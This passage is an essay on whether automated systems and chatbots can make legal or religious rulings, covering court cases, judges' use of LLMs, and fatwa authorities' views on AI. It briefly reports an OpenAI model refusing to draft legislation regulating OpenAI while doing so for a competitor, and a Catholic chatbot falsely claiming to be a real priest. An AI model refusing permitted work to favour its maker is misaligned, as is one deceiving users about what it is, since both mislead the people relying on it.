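A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, notes that the court relied on the German court's statement that a poor score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases. Whether a score counts as a decision therefore depends on what the people who receive it usually do with it. That is a better test than the one in *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin court accepted the judge's statement that the score had made no difference. If the official handling Lind's claim follows the "refuse" on his screen nearly every time,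 the same reasoning would suggest that the program made the decision, even though he signed it.

In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but saying how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Loomis had no such way to find out the weights used in his score.

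Both judgments place duties on whoever produces the score, but neither gives the producer a right to rule on anyone. Both also concern predictions about customers rather than the meaning of a law. They support the claim that responsibility should follow influence, which is weaker than the claim that authority follows influence.

### Machine readings of statutes

Regulators have begun to use AI to review rules. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites an April 2025 *New York Times* report about a tool that Elon Musk was developing while his Department of Government Efficiency was cutting federal agencies. The tool was meant to search the 100,000-plus pages of the Code of Federal Regulations for rules that were outdated or that recent Supreme Court decisions had left open to legal challenge. To find the second kind, the tool must interpret the law by comparing each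 regulation with the statute behind it and judging whether the agency went too far, even if an official makes the final decision to repeal.

An agency that adopts such a reading has less protection in court than before. Under the *Chevron* doctrine of 1984, American judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended that practice and told judges to decide for themselves what the statute means. An agency's reading can still persuade them, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Judges need not defer to a model's conclusion that a regulation is vulnerable merely because an agency has adopted it, and they will give it little weight unless the agency can supply sound reasons.

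So *Loper Bright* limits the influence of those who build an agency's tool, but only when somebody sues. It also matters less where a statute expressly leaves a term for the agency to define. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly, so an interpretation produced by the tool is more likely to stand.

The decision also gives judges more interpreting to do, and some have turned to LLMs for help. American judges often ask what a statute's words mean to ordinary speakers. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, has consulted LLMs on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance contract. LLMs are attractive for this purpose because a model trained on an enormous amount of everyday text ought to reflect everyday usage.

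Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that a language model also reflects its developer's choices. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to be helpful and polite, which changes how it uses words. The examples for this training come from a small group of researchers and contractors, and increasingly from other models. ChatGPT's fondness for "delve" apparently came from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in business English. Developers can also add hidden instructions or block certain answers.

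Curl and colleagues worry that companies will deliberately bias how their models interpret legal texts. They point out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, instructed its Grok 3 model to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed an employee and reversed the change. They also report that an OpenAI model refused to suggest template legislation for regulating OpenAI, but readily did so for its competitor Anthropic. They argue that a company with many lawsuits could tilt its model's reading of a contract or statute in its own favour, and that outsiders would struggle to prove it.

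None of these examples shows a company changing the meaning of a legal term, and one refused request is weak evidence of a policy. But companies do have the means and a motive to change meanings. That may be enough to keep an LLM from serving as a judge's authority on ordinary meaning, because a judge must be able to explain to the parties why a source deserves trust. Dictionaries have private publishers too, but a dictionary defines a word in general, whereas an LLM will apply it to a particular case, such as whether a trampoline counts as landscaping.

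The choice of model can matter even when nobody has a bad motive. Coan and Surden (2024), in *AI and Constitutional Interpretation*, asked two chatbots whether the Third Amendment, which bars the peacetime quartering of soldiers in private houses without the owner's consent, also stops a state governor from moving in. ChatGPT said no, because a governor isn't a soldier. Claude said yes, because the amendment's purpose is to protect homes from the government. Lawyers defend both ways of reading, but a judge who consulted only one chatbot would not have learned from it that there was another.

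The researchers then had both AI systems decide two recent Supreme Court cases, on abortion and on race in university admissions. Without instructions about method, both followed the existing precedents and upheld abortion rights and affirmative action. When told to be originalists, who read the Constitution according to its original meaning, both overruled those precedents. Both also changed their answers when the researchers gave them standard counterarguments. Newer models may be less easily swayed by counterarguments, but even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would reach different results under different instructions.

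Coan and Surden's "law of conservation of judgment" holds that AI moves the moral and political choices in interpretation, rather than removing them, to the choice of model, the framing of the question and the instructions. Their argument supports the second view only in part, because it matters who makes those choices. A judge who picks the model and writes the prompt has kept the judgement, perhaps without noticing. In a benefits agency, technical staff or a supplier would normally write a single prompt for all cases. If that prompt tells the model to treat unofficial advice as good cause only when it comes from a lawyer, whoever wrote it has decided Lind's case and thousands of others.

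### Can institutions take control of the system?

If authority goes to the builders, an institution could try to build its own system, as Brazil's courts have done on a large scale. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes systems that draft decisions for judges in Rio de Janeiro's state court, the labour courts and the Superior Court of Justice, and a tool that writes summaries for the Supreme Court. A national resolution of March 2025 requires courts to register their AI tools on a central platform, audit the high-risk ones and have a person review generated text before it enters a ruling. Judges may not ask generative AI what to decide. Ferrari, a Brazilian federal judge, helped draft the resolution.

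This removes much of the worry about a company's interests, but not all of it, because Brazilian judges also use commercial chatbots, often through personal subscriptions. The concern about builders also remains when a court builds its own tool. The labour courts' system was trained on rulings from every level up to the highest labour court, and it is meant to bring judges' decisions into line with prevailing precedent. A trial judge who wants to depart from that precedent must go against her own software. She has little time to do so, since the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 each working day.

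Building a system in-house does not guarantee that its rules will be correct, since state employees wrote the incorrect rules in Colorado's system. Brazil's arrangement adds a body of judges that can order changes to the tool and must answer for it.

An institution that buys its system can instead use the contract to secure access to the weights, the right to set the cut-off and the right to test each new version before the supplier installs it. Ho and colleagues argue that American agencies that adopt AI without evaluating it probably already violate procurement law. Such contract terms would have addressed several of Loomis's complaints. They are harder to get for a commercial LLM, which the company can change at any time, although a buyer could ask for a fixed version.

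Bovens and Zouridis proposed publishing the decision trees, so that citizens and interest groups could find a questionable reading and challenge it in court. They also wanted hardship clauses, which let people raise circumstances that the program ignores. Publication would work well for coded rules if the agency can still find them. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems suggest that some agencies can't. Publishing an LLM's prompt would help too, but the model itself consists of billions of numbers in which nobody can look up the meaning of "good cause".

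People can test a system without reading its code. Ho and colleagues asked the unemployment insurance chatbots of 25 American states three questions. Only 14 chatbots gave useful help on how to file a claim, and only six dealt directly with whether someone who quits for health reasons can qualify. Five states appeared to use generative AI, and their chatbots did better. Indiana's and Mississippi's got ten out of eleven harder questions right. But Florida's stated the earnings rule correctly and then concluded that $7,000 was less than one and a half times $3,000. A handful of outsiders found these errors with a list of questions, so agencies have little excuse for not checking for them.

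Wisconsin's experience during the pandemic shows why institutions should keep checking the systems they use. The state worked with Google to train a model on past decisions so that it could clear a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims. The model could release a claim for payment or leave it for a person, but it could not refuse one. It cleared the backlog in a month. The official in charge said it had "taught itself all of the eligibility rules" from four million old claims and made no mistakes. State auditors found that the agency had tested the model at the start but had no proper procedure for monitoring its accuracy afterwards. A model trained this way reproduces how officials applied the rules, including any errors they made consistently, and a test that compares its results with their old decisions would count those errors as correct.

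Tests also need questions with known answers. An auditor can check whether a chatbot gives the right earnings threshold, because the handbook states it. Lind's case has no settled answer, so an auditor who includes it must first decide the right answer, which means interpreting "good cause" herself.

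## The view that a ruling needs an author who can answer for it

An auditor who decides what "good cause" means in order to test a benefits program has made a judgment about the phrase, and her agency can ask her why. The program has made no such judgment, so on the third view its output is not a ruling.

Holders of the third view think a benefit refusal, like a pardon, a promise or a verdict, is something a person does. If a faulty printer in a governor's office produced a flawless pardon, the governor would not have pardoned anyone, even if the prisoner deserved it. Similarly, a refusal binds a claimant because someone with the power to decide considered the claim, reached a conclusion and will defend it when asked. If Marta Lind telephoned the agency after the overnight refusal to ask why a library volunteer's advice did not count, nobody there would know, because nobody had considered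 it. The person on the phone could only read out the programmers' list. On this view, even if the program's output is accurate, nobody made the ruling.

On this view, a ruling needs someone who decided the case and someone who can answer for the result. These are usually the same person, but they need not be. An official who signs without reading must answer for refusals he never thought about. A judge who dies the day after giving judgment did think about the case but can no longer answer questions about it.

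### Judges who could stand in the dock

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, begin with a concession. People often defend human judges on the ground that they catch errors of interpretation that machines miss. The two American law professors thought this plausible in 2019 but expected it to wear thin as the technology improved. They wanted an argument that would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes than the judge. It runs roughly as follows:

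1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so those who make decisions should be open to the effects of such decisions themselves.
2. This means that the person judging and the person on trial could, in some meaningful sense, always swap places. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson call this role-reversibility.
3. A judge who could swap places thinks "there but for the grace of god", and her judgement becomes part of a people's rule over itself.
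4. An AI system can't swap places, because nobody can imprison it or stop its pension.
5. So an AI system should not judge citizens, however accurate it is.

Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be on trial themselves, although they admit this was not the historical reason for juries. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

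The second premise is hard to apply strictly. A judge can order a foreigner's deportation although nobody could deport her, and many judges who rule on means-tested benefits will never need one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that such a judge is still subject to the same courts as everyone else, while a program is not.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023), Ebrahimi Afrouzi questions whether a lack of role-reversibility is reason enough to reject AI judges. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way. For instance, if the point is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never tolerate themselves, a program has no comforts of its own to protect. Ebrahimi Afrouzi still opposes AI judges, arguing in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax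 Monster* (2024) that their output rests on correlations, whereas a valid judicial decision needs a rationale.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), published in the same month as that challenge, argues that role-reversibility makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. This is more persuasive for sentencing than for benefits, since Lind is asking only for a correct reading of "good cause", not for mercy. The argument also shows at most that an AI system ought not to judge, not that its output isn't a ruling, because even a corrupt judge's ruling normally stands until a court overturns it.

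### Tasioulas on the rule of law

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the philosopher Tasioulas (2024) adopts a narrow idea of the rule of law that ought to favour machines. It is based on eight requirements from the legal theorist Lon Fuller. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, and officials must act in line with them. A program looks well suited to the last requirement, since it doesn't get tired or take bribes. Human judges can be very inconsistent. In one study of the American asylum system, which assigned cases at random, one judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. But Tasioulas holds that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's ability to weigh reasons and act on them. He argues that an AI judge could fail in three ways to respect that ability, even if it reached lawful results.

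The first concerns explanation, which may be unavailable because the supplier keeps the method secret or because even the designers can't say why the system decided as it did. An available explanation may be too technical for the person who lost, or it may give the wrong kind of reason. One program that told wolves from huskies relied on the snow in the pictures. Lex Machina, which predicts the outcomes of American patent cases, uses facts such as the names of the judges and law firms, so a true account of its predictions would contain no legal reasons. A system may also produce a sound legal argument that played no part in its decision, and Tasioulas likens such an argument to fool's gold.

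Two papers from 2026 dispute that last point. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) separates the reasons that moved a decision-maker from the reasons that count in favour of the decision, and argues that a justification needs only the second kind. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people contest it more than seeing how the algorithm works. This is persuasive where a question has one right answer. If the case law plainly excludes a library volunteer's advice, Lind has little reason to care how the program reached its decision. But "good cause" sometimes leaves room for either answer. Suppose a program refused her because of her postcode and then wrote a respectable argument about unofficial advice. Even if that argument were sound, she would have lost the money because of her postcode.

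Tasioulas's second objection, about answerability, applies even to coded rules that anyone can read. A human judge commits herself to following the law in her rulings, and to each ruling as a correct application of it. She can therefore take responsibility for a ruling before the person who lost, and Tasioulas thinks litigants value this even when they disagree with her. He holds that a program can't make such commitments. He accepts that its designers and the people who chose to use it must answer for it, but they answer to everyone it affects for the system in general, while a judge answers to one litigant for one decision. Lind's programmers could explain to her how they drew up the list, but they couldn't explain why anyone thought it right to refuse her.

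The third objection, from Tasioulas, is about reciprocity. Officials and citizens guide themselves by the same rules, and at a trial the parties argue and the judge responds. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want a judge who could be subject to such a ruling, whereas Tasioulas wants one who can take part in the reasoning. LLMs have made his objection less obvious since he first presented it in a 2021 lecture. An LLM can set out legal reasons and respond to Lind's objections one by one, though it still has no career or reputation to lose over the answer.

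Tasioulas accepts that gains in accuracy or speed might outweigh his objections in some areas of law, and he would judge each proposal separately. He also concedes that human judges can be opaque and may rationalise their decisions afterwards, but replies that a human judge could at least do better. That possibility offers little to someone whose case is one of forty refusals an official signs in an afternoon.

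Stern (2024), a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, writes in *Commentary on John Tasioulas* that there is a strong belief in most jurisdictions that AI should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present". Tasioulas's objections would remain even if AI systems became more accurate than judges.

### Three marks of recognised authority

Tasioulas is concerned with what a legal system owes people. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, asks what leads people to accept power as rightful, which is legitimacy in Weber's sense. Abiri argues that this acceptance depends on whether governance appears "reasoned, authored, and answerable". People need reasons they can follow, rules from an institution they recognise as entitled to make them, and a real chance to have a decision reconsidered. Without these, algorithmic governance becomes "governance by no one".

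This sounds like the third view but demands less. Where nobody can explain each decision, Abiri accepts substitutes such as published principles for the system, short letters of reasons and a dependable way to contest the result. The author is the public body that adopts the rules, not a person who considers the case. If parliament had openly debated and published a rule that unofficial advice never counts, and a tribunal heard appeals, the refusal of Lind's claim could have all three marks even though nobody had looked at the claim. The marks are also matters of appearance, so an agency could display them without deserving trust, a danger Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing".

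### The letter to Joseph Pintarich

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (Federal Court of Australia, 2018) shows what can happen when a court insists that a decision requires a person to have made up their mind. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of tax returns late. In November 2014 the tax office billed him for about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official with authority to decide it in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

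The two men spoke by telephone in early December. According to Celantano's note, Pintarich was to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and he asked for that in writing to show his bank. Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters, and a computer produced a letter that went out without his reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Celantano could not explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. The bank lent Pintarich the money on the basis of the letter, and he paid on the last day.

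The office then told him that it was still considering the interest. In May 2015 it demanded a further $344,604.90. A year later it waived part of the interest. It conceded that it had wrongly told him the payment would clear his debt, but noted that his account statements had continued to show interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and could not decide the matter again.

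All three appeal judges read the letter as he had, as an offer to settle everything for one sum, but he still lost by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision requires a mental process before its outward expression, and that the letter was only the expression. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much. The two judges accepted that the outcome might seem unfair, but thought such a mix-up was unlikely to happen often.

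Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that Celantano's private intentions did not matter. Celantano had the authority, the request was his to handle, and nothing warned Pintarich that the letter was a mistake. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. A court's order is a decision even when it fails to express what the judges meant, and courts have procedures for correcting it. Kerr would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would take it for a decision. A tax demand from a dog catcher would fail that test. He also doubted that such mix-ups would stay rare, since government departments already used automated systems to make decisions in bulk.

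At the hearing, the judges had asked whether Pintarich wanted to argue that the letter was a binding contract or that the office could not go back on its word. He tried, but all three held that it was too late to raise new grounds. On 17 October 2018, Australia's highest court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). Pintarich had borrowed to settle his whole debt but still owed most of the interest. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, reports that a senior tax official promised a Senate committee that taxpayers would be able to rely on automated letters in future.

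Requiring an author therefore protected the agency that had designed the template, at the expense of the man who relied on the letter. Much of the evidence of what Celantano had decided also came from him. The same test could hurt Lind. If nobody reached a conclusion on her claim, the overnight refusal may not be a decision she can appeal, although she could still demand a proper one. Defenders of the third view could avoid this by treating the requirement as a duty the agency owes to claimants. Lind could then object that nobody had considered her case, but the agency could not use its own inattention to escape a promise, a distinction the majority did not draw.

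### Committees, juries and dead legislators

Institutions have long made binding decisions that no single person can fully explain. Suppose three tribunal members hear Lind's appeal. To win, she must show that the volunteer gave her the advice and that it was reasonable to rely on it. The first member accepts both points. The second believes she got the advice but thinks she should have checked it. The third thinks anyone would have trusted such advice but doubts that she received it. Each point has two votes in her favour, yet she loses two to one because only the first member accepts both. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox. It is awkward for the tribunal, but not for the view that a ruling needs an author who can answer for it. That view allows a ruling to have several authors, and all three members made up their minds and can explain their votes.

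Juries are a harder case for this view, because in common-law countries they usually give a verdict without reasons. Their defenders can say that the jurors heard the evidence and made up their minds, that the judge's instructions to them are public, and that an appeal court can overturn a conviction. This is a fair defence, but it means accepting that a ruling can bind even if nobody ever explains it. Role-reversibility justifies juries better than answerability does.

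Courts still apply statutes passed a century ago, though nobody can question the members of parliament who passed them. But a statute is a general rule, and a ruling applies a rule to a particular person. When an old statute affects Lind, a living official or judge decides whether it covers her and can tell her why, and the present parliament can repeal it. The programmers' list is like a statute, except that no living person decides whether it fits her case.

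### Computers that decide by statute

Legislatures can also give a computer's output the force of an official decision. Section 2 of Britain's Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Under Australia's *National Health Act 1953* (AustLII), the person responsible for an arrangement to use a program counts as having taken whatever action the program takes. Huggins cites a 2017 list of 29 provisions, across 11 Australian federal agencies, that let computers decide on an officer's behalf. Someone in Lind's position in Britain could therefore receive a legally valid refusal that no person had considered.

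These laws show that a ruling can bind in law without a person having made up their mind. They are weaker evidence against the requirement that somebody answer for it. Both statutes make a person responsible for the computer, and the Australian one lets that person substitute a new decision if satisfied that the program's was incorrect. Legislators would have had no reason to treat the program's action as a person's if they had thought that a decision needed no responsible person.

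But someone who is responsible for a computer's operation may be able to say only that it ran as intended. Lind wants to know why a library volunteer's advice doesn't count. Unless the officer must explain that too, Lind learns no more than she did on the telephone. The Australian power of correction also helps only people whose cases come to the responsible person's attention.

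## Religious rulings and the chain of licensed scholars

A Muslim who asks a question and receives a fatwa, an Islamic legal opinion, can ask who taught the person who wrote it, and who taught that teacher. Marta Lind might find out who was responsible for the benefits computer, but not how anyone had become qualified to interpret "good cause". Sunni Islam, the larger of the religion's two main branches, has an old way of showing that someone is qualified, and its scholars now have to decide whether a chatbot can have any place in it.

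### How a mufti acquires standing

The pattern comes from the isnad, the chain of people who passed on a report of what the Prophet Muhammad said or did. Each person heard the report from the one before, back to somebody who had known the Prophet. Scholars judged a report largely by its chain, checking whether each person was honest, had a good memory and could have met the next. They treated even a wise saying as weak evidence of the Prophet's words if its chain was broken.

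A student who had studied a text with a scholar could receive an ijaza, a licence to pass it on, which often listed the scholar's own teachers. Later, some medieval ijazas also licensed the holder to teach law and give fatwas. The licence came from a person rather than a college, so its value depended on who had signed it. Today states appoint some muftis, the scholars qualified to give fatwas. But many people who complete the academic training never officially qualify, according to Tsourlaki's *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt* (2022).

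Learning alone has never qualified someone to be a mufti. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, follows the thirteenth-century jurist Ibn al-Salah in listing the main conditions for the role. A mufti must be a Muslim who is legally accountable for his acts, honest, upright, of sound mind, vigilant and able to derive rulings. Nobody may rely on a person who lacks these qualities, even if he is capable of original legal reasoning.

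Muslims have disagreed about how much original reasoning a mufti needs. Tsourlaki reports that many scholars required it between the eighth and eleventh centuries, but that by the fourteenth some thought it undesirable. A mufti could instead apply what earlier scholars had settled. Ibn Taymiyya, a jurist of that period, went to prison for departing from the consensus on divorce. He held that a husband who pronounces a divorce three times in one sitting has divorced his wife only once, so he may still take her back. The consensus counted three divorces, which ended the marriage for good. Egypt adopted essentially his position in its divorce law in 1929.

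Most believers can't check a mufti's reasoning. Following a scholar without examining his proofs is called taqlid, and its usual justification is the Quran's instruction to "ask the people of knowledge if you do not know". The layperson's duty is to choose carefully whom to ask, much as a patient chooses a doctor. Unlike a judge's ruling, a fatwa does not normally bind the person who asked for it, and that person can consult another mufti. Some fatwas have nevertheless influenced laws on marriage and inheritance.

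The blame for a wrong fatwa depends on who gave it. Muslims attribute to the Prophet a saying that puts the sin of an ignorant fatwa on its giver. Another saying promises two rewards to a judge who reasons properly and gets it right, and one to a judge who reasons properly but errs. An honest mistake by a competent scholar is therefore no sin. Jurists disagreed about whether a mufti must pay for the loss a wrong fatwa causes. Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini, who died in 1027, held that a qualified mufti must pay if he contradicts a definitive proof, but that an unqualified one need not, because the questioner was careless to consult him. By his reasoning, people who act on a chatbot's answer would probably have to bear their own losses.

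### Followers, rabbis and bishops

Twelver Shia Islam, the main religion of Iran, gives laypeople a larger part in deciding who has authority. Believers who are not qualified jurists follow a marja, a senior jurist they choose because they think he is the most learned one alive. They may rely on the testimony of experts or on his general reputation. He publishes a handbook of rulings, which he may later revise, and followers can switch to another jurist if they conclude that he is more learned. Other scholars vouch for a marja's learning, but no office appoints him, and he would not be a marja without followers. Most Shia jurists don't allow a believer to start following a marja who has died. That would seem to rule out a chatbot trained on a dead marja's collected rulings, however faithfully it reproduced them.

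Jewish tradition traces ordination to Moses, but the original chain broke in late antiquity. Rabbis in Safed tried to restore it in 1538 but met opposition in Jerusalem. Ordination today certifies that a teacher considers a rabbi competent to answer questions of halakha, Jewish religious law. Hard questions go to a posek, or decisor, whose rulings other rabbis accept because of his reputation.

In the Talmud, an error about a settled text voids a ruling, but a ruling may stand if the error was one of judgement between respectable opinions. The Mishnah, the older text on which the Talmud comments, tells of Rabbi Tarfon, who ruled that a cow with no womb was unfit to eat and fed it to the dogs. The sages then permitted such cows, and a physician told them that no cow left Alexandria without having its womb removed. Tarfon expected to lose his donkey paying for the cow, but Rabbi Akiva told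 him that a recognised expert need not pay. Someone without that recognition must pay, which is the reverse of al-Isfarayini's rule.

In the Catholic Church, the authority to teach comes with office and belongs to the pope and the bishops in communion with him, whom the Church regards as successors of the apostles. A theologian does not have this authority, even if she knows far more than her bishop. The Church holds that its most solemn definitions cannot be wrong, but those in office can revise other teaching. In 2018 Pope Francis changed the official summary of doctrine, which had allowed the death penalty in rare cases, to call the penalty inadmissible. The Vatican described this as a development of doctrine, not a correction. Church courts rule on individual cases, such as whether a marriage was valid, and their rulings can be appealed as far as Rome.

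A Sunni questioner who doubts an answer can go to another mufti, and a Shia believer can change marja. A Jewish questioner may find that other rabbis reject the ruling, and a Catholic has to appeal within the hierarchy or wait for it to correct the ruling. All of these ways of correcting an error depend on knowing who issued the ruling.

### Egypt's fatwa on asking chatbots

On 22 September 2025, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir Ayyad, ruled that relying on AI applications to obtain a fatwa is impermissible. He was answering someone who often put religious questions to several such applications. Dar Al-Ifta, the state body he heads, published the ruling as fatwa no. 8784.

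Ayyad reasoned that using AI is lawful in principle. He cited a Quranic verse according to which God has put everything in heaven and earth at people's service, and a saying of the Prophet that whatever God has left unmentioned is pardoned. In his view, the ruling on any particular use depends on its purpose, so using AI for a prohibited end is prohibited and using it for a recommended end is recommended.

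A fatwa, however, is a grave matter. The thirteenth-century scholar al-Nawawi called the mufti an heir of the prophets who risks making mistakes, and likened him to somebody who signs on God's behalf. Ayyad then gave his reasons for thinking that AI applications fall short:

- their answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings;
- they follow no sound method for deriving rulings and don't know which sources are authoritative;
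- they cannot assess the information they start from or the conclusions they reach;
- rulings that rest on custom and people's interests change with time, place, circumstances and persons.

For the last reason he relied on al-Qarafi, another thirteenth-century jurist, who condemned scholars for applying rulings based on a custom after the custom had changed. Suppose two men each tell a chatbot that they said "you are divorced" to their wives during a quarrel. One was using a local expression of anger that nobody there takes literally, and the other meant it and had already divorced his wife twice. A mufti who questioned them might tell the first that he is still married and the second that his marriage is over. A chatbot that took the two identical messages at face value would give both men the same answer.

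Al-Qarafi criticised scholars who copied old opinions without asking about the person in front of them, as some still do. His criticism is a good reason to distrust a chatbot that answers at once, but a chatbot can also ask questions. Most of Ayyad's reasons concern performance, and he limited his conclusion to present technology, writing that "no current applications" match human flexibility. IslamOnline's 2026 review of Samar al-Saafi's 2025 book on generative AI and fatwas reports that her tests of ChatGPT and Gemini found errors of method, distorted texts and invented content. The best models are now much stronger than the ones she could have tested.

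Two other arguments would still apply if models improved. In July 2026 Mustafa Abdel Karim, an adviser to the Grand Mufti, said on television that AI would not be fit to give a fatwa even if it reported the jurists' opinions correctly, according to Vetogate's report on the dangers of AI in issuing fatwas (2026). Somebody must still weigh those opinions for a particular questioner. He also described a fatwa as personal. Ayyad, in *Resolving Family Issues*, adds that AI "does not bear the responsibility of a mufti". He worries about a user who reads that a spouse is sinful or a divorce effective and acts on it immediately. This is a religious version of the third view, since he would object even if the answer were right.

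According to the same essay, Ayyad allows people to use AI to find sources, learn basic concepts, compare scholars' opinions, get past a language barrier and prepare a question for a scholar. He would teach a teenager that asking AI about religion is not necessarily wrong, but that a serious personal or family matter should then go to a qualified person. The fatwa authority similarly ruled in January 2026 that relying independently or entirely on AI to interpret the Quran is forbidden, according to Aaj News' *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026).

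### Religious institutions that use AI

Two months before the fatwa, Ayyad called in Al-Ahram Weekly's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence* (2025) for AI to become part of issuing fatwas. His institution has since prepared its own AI platform, Hasin, which holds 10 million fatwas and 30 million legal and linguistic entries, according to Shorouk News' report on the platform (2026). Loay Ali (2026) reported in the newspaper Youm7 on 23 October 2026 that the launch was two days away, but on 26 November a column in Vetogate still described it as forthcoming.

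In November, Ali reported Ayyad's defence that Hasin, unlike general AI applications, works inside a closed and secured body of knowledge. The next day, Ali reported Ayyad's assurance that Hasin does not replace scholars, because a fatwa requires an understanding of the questioner's circumstances. A closed collection should reduce invented quotations, but it does less to account for those circumstances. If Hasin answers the public without a mufti reading each reply, Egyptians will have to treat its answers as information, whatever the platform calls them.

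Dubai tried the automatic version first, when its Islamic affairs department launched Virtual Ifta in October 2019 with answers to roughly 200 questions about prayer, according to The New Arab's *Virtual mufti*. Users chose from four topics, including purity and zakat, the compulsory charitable payment. As they typed, the program suggested model questions with similar wording, and when they picked one it returned a fatwa from its database. It answered only if its confidence that it had understood the question reached 85 per cent, according to Al Bawaba's *Virtual Mufti to Tell You What's Haram and Halal Now in Dubai* (2019). That figure measured only whether the program had understood the question, so it could meet the threshold and still return a fatwa that did not suit the person asking.

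Muftis had approved the stored fatwas, but they did not check each reply. A notice warned users that errors were possible and asked them to report any. The service was gone by March 2022. Tsourlaki supposes that few people used it, while Pimentel says in *Chat GPMufti* that the government had turned to more commercial uses of AI.

Dubai uses AI to help prepare fatwas. *Dubai's Islamic Affairs Department Uses AI for Accurate Religious Guidance*, an undated news report, describes an internal system that analyses past fatwas and approved legal sources. Muftis review its drafts and write fatwas on questions nobody has answered before, specialists audit the result, and a group of muftis discusses complex cases. Singapore's Islamic council also uses a tailored LLM for research, and its religious teachers oversee the final rulings, according to *Use of Generative AI by Muslims in Singapore*, a statement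 from the culture ministry.

Pimentel reports that Iran's Qom Seminary, the largest Shia institution in the world, has partnered with the city's leading AI research centre. Religious leaders there describe AI as another tool for clerics. A technology official in Qom told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that AI could help a senior cleric issue a fatwa in five hours instead of 50 days, though it could not replace him. The marja whose name is on the fatwa would still be answerable for it, but would have spent much less time on the question.

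Some Catholic chatbots answer users without a cleric as intermediary. Magisterium AI, from the private company Longbeard, draws on Church documents and cites them, leaving readers to check the answers. In April 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that defends the faith, launched a character in clerical dress called Father Justin. It told users that it was a real priest and that a sports drink could replace water in baptism. Within days the organisation had removed the collar and the title and relaunched it as a lay character named Justin. The baptism error needed a software correction, but the false claim to be a priest would have been just as serious if every answer had been right.

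### What the Vatican has said about responsibility

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, with Pope Francis's approval, published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It holds that humans, unlike machines, are moral agents, and that people who make decisions with AI keep ultimate responsibility for them. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI (*Newsweek*, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026).

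Leo was more specific when he spoke to AI scientists on 30 October 2026. He warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. He thought many of the ethical principles were already known and that the world now needed institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Catholic World News (October 2026) reports the speech in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*.

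His list would cover bail and sentencing, but probably not a late benefits claim. Requiring human oversight also demands less than requiring a human decision. The official who can overrule the "refuse" on his screen arguably oversees Lind's case even if he never overrules it. *Antiqua et nova* would hold him and his agency responsible either way, but it does not settle how much of the interpreting he must do himself.

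### Websites and preachers had already weakened the chain

The chain of licensed scholars had weakened before people began asking chatbots for rulings. Tsourlaki argues that each new medium, from print in the nineteenth century to social media, reduced the authority of trained scholars because it let anyone offer an interpretation to a large audience. Self-appointed muftis now appear on television, YouTube and Facebook. Many imams, whose job is to lead prayers, also give fatwas without legal training. In October 2020 an eighteen-year-old beheaded a French teacher who had been the target of a local fatwa, which the interior minister attributed to "an activist".

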